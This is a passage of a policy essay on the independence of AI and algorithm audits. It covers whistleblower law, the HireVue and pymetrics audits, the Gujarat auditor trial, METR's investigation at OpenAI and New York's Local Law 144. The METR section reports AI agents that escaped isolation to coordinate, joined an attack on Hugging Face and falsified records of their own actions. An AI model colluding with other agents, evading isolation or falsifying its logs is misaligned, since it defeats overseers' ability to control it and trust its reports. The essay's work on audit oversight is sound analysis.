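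Both accounts may be partly right. According to the researchers' open letter, internal policies were still being written during the investigation, so someone could break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate audit work. Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may tell the outside auditor. They could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone assigned to an audit.

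Access to the board matters because a manager can otherwise block a warning. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that a supervisor rejected his safety proposals and fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the allegation is true, a reporting line that bypassed the supervisor would have helped.

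A reporting line to the board is only as good as the board itself. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon returned, and Fortune (2024) reported that three directors focused on safety lost their seats. Under the professional standards that Gomez and colleagues draw on, the board has a say in removing the chief audit executive, but this does not directly protect the rest of the audit staff.

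Whistleblower law is a further safeguard when a company doesn't act on its employees' warnings. Ordinary US protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch also point out that retaliation is hard to prove when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal.

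California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with part of this. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly pass those reports to their directors.

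The law has gaps that matter for audits. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most internal safety auditors, but not the outside specialists whom Gomez and colleagues would bring in. The law also protects only reports made to government authorities or certain people within the company, so an employee who takes a concern only to an outside evaluator such as METR cannot rely on these provisions.

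## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

A company can decline to rehire an outside auditor, though it cannot dismiss one as it can an employee. Auditors who depend on repeat business therefore have a reason to be lenient. In 2020 two American vendors of hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid for an outside audit, and both received favourable verdicts. The auditors worked under very different terms, and a much larger study of pymetrics in 2026 found a problem that the earlier audit was not designed to detect.

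### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's use of AI to judge interviews was unfair and deceptive, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). HireVue denied doing anything illegal. The following spring it brought in O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm led by Cathy O'Neil.

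The audit covered one use of one product, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers (ORCAA, *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, 2020). The assessments scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication. Employers interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome the employer chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* criticises this omission because models of this kind are the most likely to be biased. Performance reviews, for example, may reflect past bias in the workplace, and a model trained to predict them can learn that bias.

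ORCAA described the audit as an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then arranged their concerns on a grid and worked with HireVue on a list of remedies. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that the auditors also read documents and tried the platform as candidates would. But Brookings points out that they did not analyse HireVue's data themselves or test its models directly.

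Even this limited method revealed that HireVue's software set aside videos from some ethnic groups for human scoring more often than videos from others. Overall, it set aside about 5 per cent of videos because they contained too little speech. HireVue traced the difference mainly to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. It began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA's report gives no figures on whether the affected candidates then got better or worse results.

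ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also disclosed that it had taken HireVue's word for which remedies were complete. It ended the report by describing HireVue's decision to seek an audit and act on it as evidence that the company cares about fairness, a claim ORCAA had not tested.

HireVue (2021) announced the result in January and quoted the favourable sentence. It called the audited assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had described it as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a difficult case because there is more to learn from difficult cases. HireVue also said that the two firms would continue to work together.

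According to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), critics accused HireVue of a publicity stunt, and the company replied that it had made the audit report public. Readers could request the report on HireVue's website, but Brookings objected that the company had put it behind a nondisclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues cite the case as an example of how a company that controls publication can manipulate a consultant's work.

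This doesn't prove that the fee softened ORCAA's judgement. ORCAA stated the limits of its work openly, and the clearest distortion was in the client's later press release. A contract can guard against such distortion by giving the auditor the right to publish the full report and correct the client in public.

### pymetrics and Northeastern University

Applicants screened by pymetrics play online games, and a model compares their play with that of successful employees in the same job. The company said it released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule, which requires a model to recommend people from the least-favoured group at least 80 per cent as often as people from the most-favoured group.

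A team from Northeastern University checked this claim in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call their method a "cooperative audit": outsiders examine a company's private material with its consent. They asked five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client trick the process into approving a biased model by supplying manipulated data?
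- Could a member of staff release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the fairness test misleading?

Before the audit, the university and pymetrics signed a contract that set the audit's scope. The team agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. The audit also didn't examine whether the games predict success at work, or review the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

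Within these limits, the team saw far more than ORCAA had. It read the source code and the working files from seven client projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random, and received the complete data for one project. It kept its tests secret from the company. At the end, it watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that pymetrics used the code the team had examined.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the money arrived before the team delivered its findings. The company could comment on drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the team discussed it in public, but the team had the final say over the text. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract and the budget. He also published an agreement not to work for any competitor of pymetrics, which the company had required before it would show him its code.

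The team found that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The team tried to sneak a biased model past the test and failed. However, it found a gap in the software that would have let an employee release a model without running the fairness test. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this, which the team considered reasonable protection. The team also found that missing game results were more common in some groups than in others, but the way pymetrics filled in the missing results did not change whether the model passed. Overall, the team concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

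This audit prompted the open letter about pymetrics's payment and its employees' co-authorship. Wilson and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people who could afford to work for nothing would do them, and graduate students would bear much of the burden. They also said that pymetrics had contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but had not altered the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the report for the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They removed one section from the public version at pymetrics's request because it described proprietary methods.

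Payment in advance is a safeguard because the company cannot withhold the fee if it dislikes the result. But it doesn't stop auditors from hoping for another grant, or the company from influencing the scope of the audit. Pymetrics had helped set the scope of its audit, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### What the agreed scope left out

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022, a period that includes the summer of the audit. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable.

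But US guidance applies the four-fifths rule to each job separately. When the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data. These positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 26 per cent of all applications from that group. The researchers expect this is an undercount, because most applicants had not stated their race.

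The two studies are compatible because Wilson and colleagues checked pymetrics' pre-release test, which used a reference group of past players, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at actual applicants. Wilson and colleagues had warned that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They considered the company's annual checks a reasonable safeguard, but their audit did not cover those checks. So although a careful team answered the agreed questions correctly, employers still did not know how the software was treating their own applicants.

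The 2026 researchers also relied on pymetrics, which supplied the data. They chose their own question, and their contract let the company review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication or change the conclusions. pymetrics has a new owner, Harver, which did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) sought comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Lichtenberg notes, and the researchers acknowledge, that other vendors may see the result and decide not to share their data.

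### The Gujarat trial

The hiring cases cannot show how much it matters when a company chooses and pays its auditor, because the two audits differed in so many other ways. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

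| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on it |

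To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also sent the second team to a sample of plants under the old system. In 29 per cent of cases the auditor had reported a plant as within the legal limit when it was not. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Some auditors probably took no readings at all, since plants could buy an audit for less than the measurements would have cost.

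Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

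Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. The trial therefore does not show that a central fund alone would reduce false reports by 80 per cent.

The old system already required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reporting was common anyway, which suggests that rotation does little by itself, since the next auditor also wants the plant's business. There is still a reason to rotate auditors: Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation after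 the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it.

Evidence from finance, like the trial, suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is what one would expect if fees influence judgement, but the comparison was not an experiment, and companies differ in many ways.

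### When access takes the place of a fee

Fees are less of a concern for most frontier evaluators. METR takes none from developers, and taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes. But they all need access to models and records that only the developer can provide, and the developer can usually refuse.

Access also affects who can publish. The UK institute has reported its findings about unreleased models, but Apollo Research's doubts about its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in Anthropic's system card. Because the contracts are rarely public, outsiders seldom learn who can delay a report or end the arrangement.

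METR had a light form of access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. Anthropic framed the question by writing the argument about its own models, which METR then assessed. Brundage and colleagues place this review at AAL-1, their lowest assurance level. An invited reviewer can still disagree with the company, as METR did in 2026 over Anthropic's report on automated research.

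### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to join its ongoing investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The terms of METR's work are unusually well documented because OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe them in outline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed.

METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level. An evaluator that had to buy this access might not have been able to do the work, so even an unpaid investigation can depend on what the audited company gives for free.

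OpenAI chose the period METR could study, from 26 June to 13 July. The company excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own systems, and its plans for preventing another attack. METR could therefore examine how the agents behaved but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

Within that scope, METR's access grew as the work went on. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. In its first private report, METR questioned how OpenAI had selected the data, and the company invited the team back to resolve those questions. In a second report, METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team a third time and gave it a fuller set. By the end METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board. METR had so much material that it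 had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

The findings were unfavorable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also worked out how to falsify parts of the records of their own actions.

OpenAI had more control over what the public could read. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information to limit the public version to 30, and METR had to paraphrase others. To help readers judge the effect, METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

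METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR depends on good relationships with developers, and it knew that its work might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these concerns had affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its main conclusions.

METR faced a milder form of the Gujarat problem. The factory auditors risked losing a fee, while METR risked losing access for itself and other investigators. There is no sign that METR falsified anything, and it disclosed the pressure voluntarily. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been different without that pressure.

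In a reply to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter blamed OpenAI, not METR, for this and objected to "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested that if companies would not agree to this, the law should require it for incidents above a set level of severity.

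METR has asked for something similar but less demanding. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by AI agents and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. If developers committed to this in advance, their decision to invite researchers would depend less on whether they had liked the last report.

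### Remedies when auditors are scarce

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor. They also call for cooling-off periods, during which people who move between a developer and an auditor cannot do certain work.

So few people can do this work that strict rules could leave a developer with no qualified auditor. This is the main practical objection, but it is much stronger against some remedies than others.

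A pooled fund needs no additional auditors. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size, and it could pay existing evaluators a fixed rate, as the fund in Gujarat did. It would also need to cover computing costs so that evaluators did not have to rely on free credits. The fund would help most with evaluators that charge fees, but it would do little about the pressure METR described unless developers also promised access in advance.

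Having a regulator assign auditors is harder. Gujarat had enough private audit firms to compete on price, and they all took much the same measurements. A random draw among frontier evaluators might send experts on deception to assess a biological risk. A regulator could instead match evaluators to the subject, and small organisations could combine their staff for a large audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A weaker option would let the developer nominate an auditor and the regulator reject the choice, much as the US Department of Justice can with the reviewer of Meta's advertising system. The company would keep some influence, but it could not simply pick the most agreeable candidate.

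A cooling-off period that kept everyone who had recently worked for any developer out of auditing could exclude some of the best-qualified people. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would keep more of that expertise available. Developers' own demands can also reduce the number of available auditors. If each developer required the kind of non-compete agreement that pymetrics required of Wilson, and applied it to other audits as well as to jobs, a small evaluator could work for only one developer.

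Disclosure costs almost nothing, and auditors can start immediately. Northeastern's published contract and METR's account of its terms are good examples to follow. But disclosure helps only people who read the details. ORCAA was honest about the limitations of its audit, yet HireVue still described the audit as more representative than it was.

Reputation is a weaker substitute for these rules in algorithm auditing than in finance, according to Brookings. If a company collapses soon after an auditor approves its accounts, investors know whom to blame. The harm from a biased hiring tool is spread among many applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. A frontier model could cause harm that everyone notices, but damage to the auditor's reputation after the fact would do little to remedy it.

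Repeat visits may be the part of the Gujarat trial that frontier auditors could copy most easily. A government institute could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, which would take far less work than a second audit. The institute would need access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards. The results would also be harder to interpret than pollution readings, because a more skilled team may find a dangerous ability that another missed. Tying an evaluator's pay to agreement with the second team would therefore be unwise, since it could punish the evaluator for being more skilled. But if an evaluator repeatedly missed abilities that others found, developers and regulators would have a good reason to stop relying on it.

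## New York City's mandatory hiring audits

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits and helped decide what the auditors would examine. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, instead requires audits of hiring software and sets the main question in advance. It provides the longest record of what happens when a law requires companies to audit commercial algorithms. Researchers who looked for the audits found few, and could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law.

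### What employers must do

Employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The law places no duties on the vendors that build most of these tools.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). They cover software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover a manager who gives the software's ranking and the candidate's interview equal weight.

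The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose the auditor. In one of the rule's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor data from several employers.

The audit must compare how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give candidates ten business days' notice and explain how to request an alternative process, though it need not offer one.

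An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, according to the text of the law on intro.nyc. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost $547,500.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish terrible results, keep using the tool and still comply, although other laws against discrimination continue to apply. DCWP's rule gives the example of an invented employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, a third of the rate for the highest-scoring groups. The example shows how to report that result, but the rule doesn't require the employer to do anything about it.

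### The impact ratio and the people it leaves out

The required statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 45 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.90. That is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that Local Law 144 does not adopt.

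Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. This can hide a gap near the top of the ranking, where employers often choose. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, the selection rates are 7 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.43, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

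Applicants who don't state their race or sex cause a further problem. The auditor has to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far the missing people could change a result. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 40 applicants of unknown sex:

| Assumption about the 40 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
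|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the required audit | 45 of 100, or 45% | 0.90 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them | 45 of 140, or 32% | 0.64 |
| All are women, and the tool selected them | 85 of 140, or 61% | 1.21 |

In general, if the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, held fixed, gives the range for the impact ratio. A value above 1 means women were selected at a higher rate than men.

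Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. But even if only 20 of the 40 were women, the same calculation would give a range of 0.75 to 1.08. The published figure of 0.90 therefore doesn't establish whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

Small groups make the ratio unreliable even when no data are missing. In another of the rule's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but the audits are often of little use to Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as a result.

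### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

Wright and colleagues could not say that any particular one of the other employers was breaking the law, even though surveys suggest that hiring software is common. A company with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might never have heard of the law. It might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have had an audit done but withheld the results because publishing them seemed legally risky. Or the students might have missed an audit posted on an obscure page. Employers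 may also send applicants their notices by post or email, where a researcher wouldn't see them.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence that a company has complied with the law but cannot tell whether it had to. The term does not imply that the company broke the law. Researchers can count the employers that have posted an audit, but they cannot calculate how many have broken the law.

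The cause is the law's definition of a covered tool. Two employers can rent identical software but give it different weight in their decisions, so that only one of them needs an audit. Applicants and researchers cannot see the internal procedures that determine this weight. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

Employers also have a reason to decide that they are not covered. A company that publishes a low impact ratio may be supplying evidence for a discrimination case against itself, and federal authorities have not promised to spare companies that publish under a local law. Such a case could cost far more than the city's penalties. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from not publishing them.

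This may help explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. The tools could be fair, or employers could have published only favourable audits.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection and employers posted the reports in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team had to save its own copies. The lead author works at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring software, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

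The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors, and covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An employer that keeps using a covered tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

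In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study's 96 per cent favourable is a share of individual ratios. The 386 ratios in that study came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4 per cent of ratios are low, a report with 30 of them will contain about one low ratio on average.

An audit with many small groups can easily produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53 per cent figure does not show that half of the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone, and the disadvantaged group varied. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear trend.

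The high ratios are just as hard to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. When the researchers calculated the possible range for each ratio, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which would breach the four-fifths rule. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28 per cent.

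Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. At least one of these used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, so it could not detect bias in the hiring tool. Another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

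Three-quarters of the reports used real data, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. The law lets an employer that already uses a tool rely on pooled data from several companies, as long as it contributes its own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain some of the same results. Pooling makes an audit less useful to someone applying to one of those companies. As the pymetrics data showed, an acceptable pooled ratio can also hide adverse impact in particular jobs.

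Even simple requirements caused confusion. The law defines a group's impact ratio as its rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Employers must also publish the date they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86 per cent of the audits.

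Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", even in audits where nearly all the demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since a client whose tool failed could stop using it and publish nothing. But applicants who see "passed" can't tell how many tools failed in private, or whether a tool could fail at all.

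### Auditors without the data

Some of these weaknesses arose because the auditors could not get what they needed. In a 2024 study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors who had worked under the law. These auditors often had serious trouble obtaining data they considered necessary. They also worried that the rules were so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering figures.

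The law makes this problem hard to avoid. It requires the employer to get the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data and has no duty to share them. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the model or the data. The city had a practical reason to draft the law this way, because it has authority over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

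Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require de facto white-box access, in which auditors test the system remotely. Auditors do not need this access to calculate an impact ratio from a spreadsheet of results, but they probably need it to find out why the ratio is low or whether the spreadsheet is complete.

### How the city checked

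DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. This was unlikely to work, because an applicant who receives no notice may never learn that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and inquiries. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had received few complaints and had not tried to find out why. Because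 so many calls didn't reach it, the department couldn't take the low number as a sign that employers were obeying the law.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had a workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when it judged these cases.

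These were potential violations that nobody had yet tested in a formal case. They concern whether employers followed the audit rules, so they don't show that 17 tools were biased. Even so, this was an easy test of the department's work, because the department had taken the 32 names from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of these companies had at least published something. Reviewing published audits wouldn't reveal an employer that ignored the law altogether.

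DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

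Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm would gain business from stricter enforcement, but its account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

### A more aggressive department

In December 2025 the city's incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Samuel Levine to run DCWP, and both took office in January. As a federal official, Levine had rejected Facebook's explanation for shutting down New York University's advertising research. The department soon became more active. In two early cases unrelated to hiring algorithms, it sued the delivery company Motoclick over couriers' pay and won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged illegal fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*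 (2026).

By the autumn, AI had become a clearer priority for the department. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department had blamed its passive approach on limited resources, an explanation that is weaker now that it has more staff.

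New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The study could examine what happens to people after an employer adopts a tool, which a table of impact ratios does not show.

### The case for a first step

Local Law 144 has led companies to publish information they would otherwise have kept private. Before it took effect, researchers learned about commercial hiring tools mainly from outside tests and a few voluntary audits. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish them. A confidential scheme might have produced equally poor audits without anyone noticing.

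The law also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that had done published audits by late 2024, and Wright and colleagues see the law as a chance to experiment with methods. A new profession needs paying clients, and accountants and pollution auditors also get much of their work from legal requirements. But the Gujarat trial showed that such a market can reward inaccurate audits when clients choose and pay their auditors. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial interest in their clients but still lets clients choose and pay them.

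The law may have changed employers' behaviour even without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools. That is a benefit if the tools were biased, but an employer may also abandon a fair tool to avoid the paperwork and return to human screeners, who may be biased themselves and don't have to be audited.

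The defence is weakest on how the law is meant to help job seekers. They are supposed to read the audits and avoid unfair employers, which would push companies towards better tools. To do this, applicants would have to find the report, understand the ratios and have other jobs to choose from. A research team spent hundreds of hours just finding the reports.

### Who sets the scope?

The law set auditors a precise question, as Raji and colleagues recommend for audits in general, and required public results. That was not enough, because employers could decide whether the law covered them, auditors had poor access to data, and no one had to act on the findings. This supports Raji and colleagues' suspicion that one well-designed feature of an audit system cannot make up for weaknesses in the others. Sceptics can cite the same record as proof that audits produce paperwork, but it cannot show whether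 the city would have banned biased tools without the audit law.

Coverage is the most basic of these weaknesses, because a company that decides it is exempt avoids every other requirement. A regulator needs to check coverage from outside, which is hard when coverage depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. This would make audits much easier to find, but employers that considered themselves exempt would still not register. The city would also need to broaden its definition of a covered tool, or require exempt employers to declare the tools they use and explain why they are exempt. Audit laws for frontier developers could avoid much of this problem by basing coverage on facts that are easier to verify,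 such as a company's revenue.

The required audit is also narrow. It covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, and it does not test whether the tool can identify good workers. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped shape both the list of characteristics and the definition of a covered tool. The city code, as published by American Legal Publishing, sets only a minimum, since it defines a bias audit as including the test for unequal impact but "not limited to" it. Yet nearly all the auditors whose work Gerchick and colleagues reviewed examined only the required groups, which is consistent with Goodman and Tréhu's warning about measurable standards.

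DCWP could fix some of these problems without a new law. The test of whether a tool outweighs every other factor comes from the department's rule, not from the law, and the department narrowed its definition after employers, vendors and others commented on the first draft. It could widen the definition again through the same process. It could also look for violations without waiting for complaints. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had the power to do this and had rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave it no such power.

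## Audit laws for frontier developers

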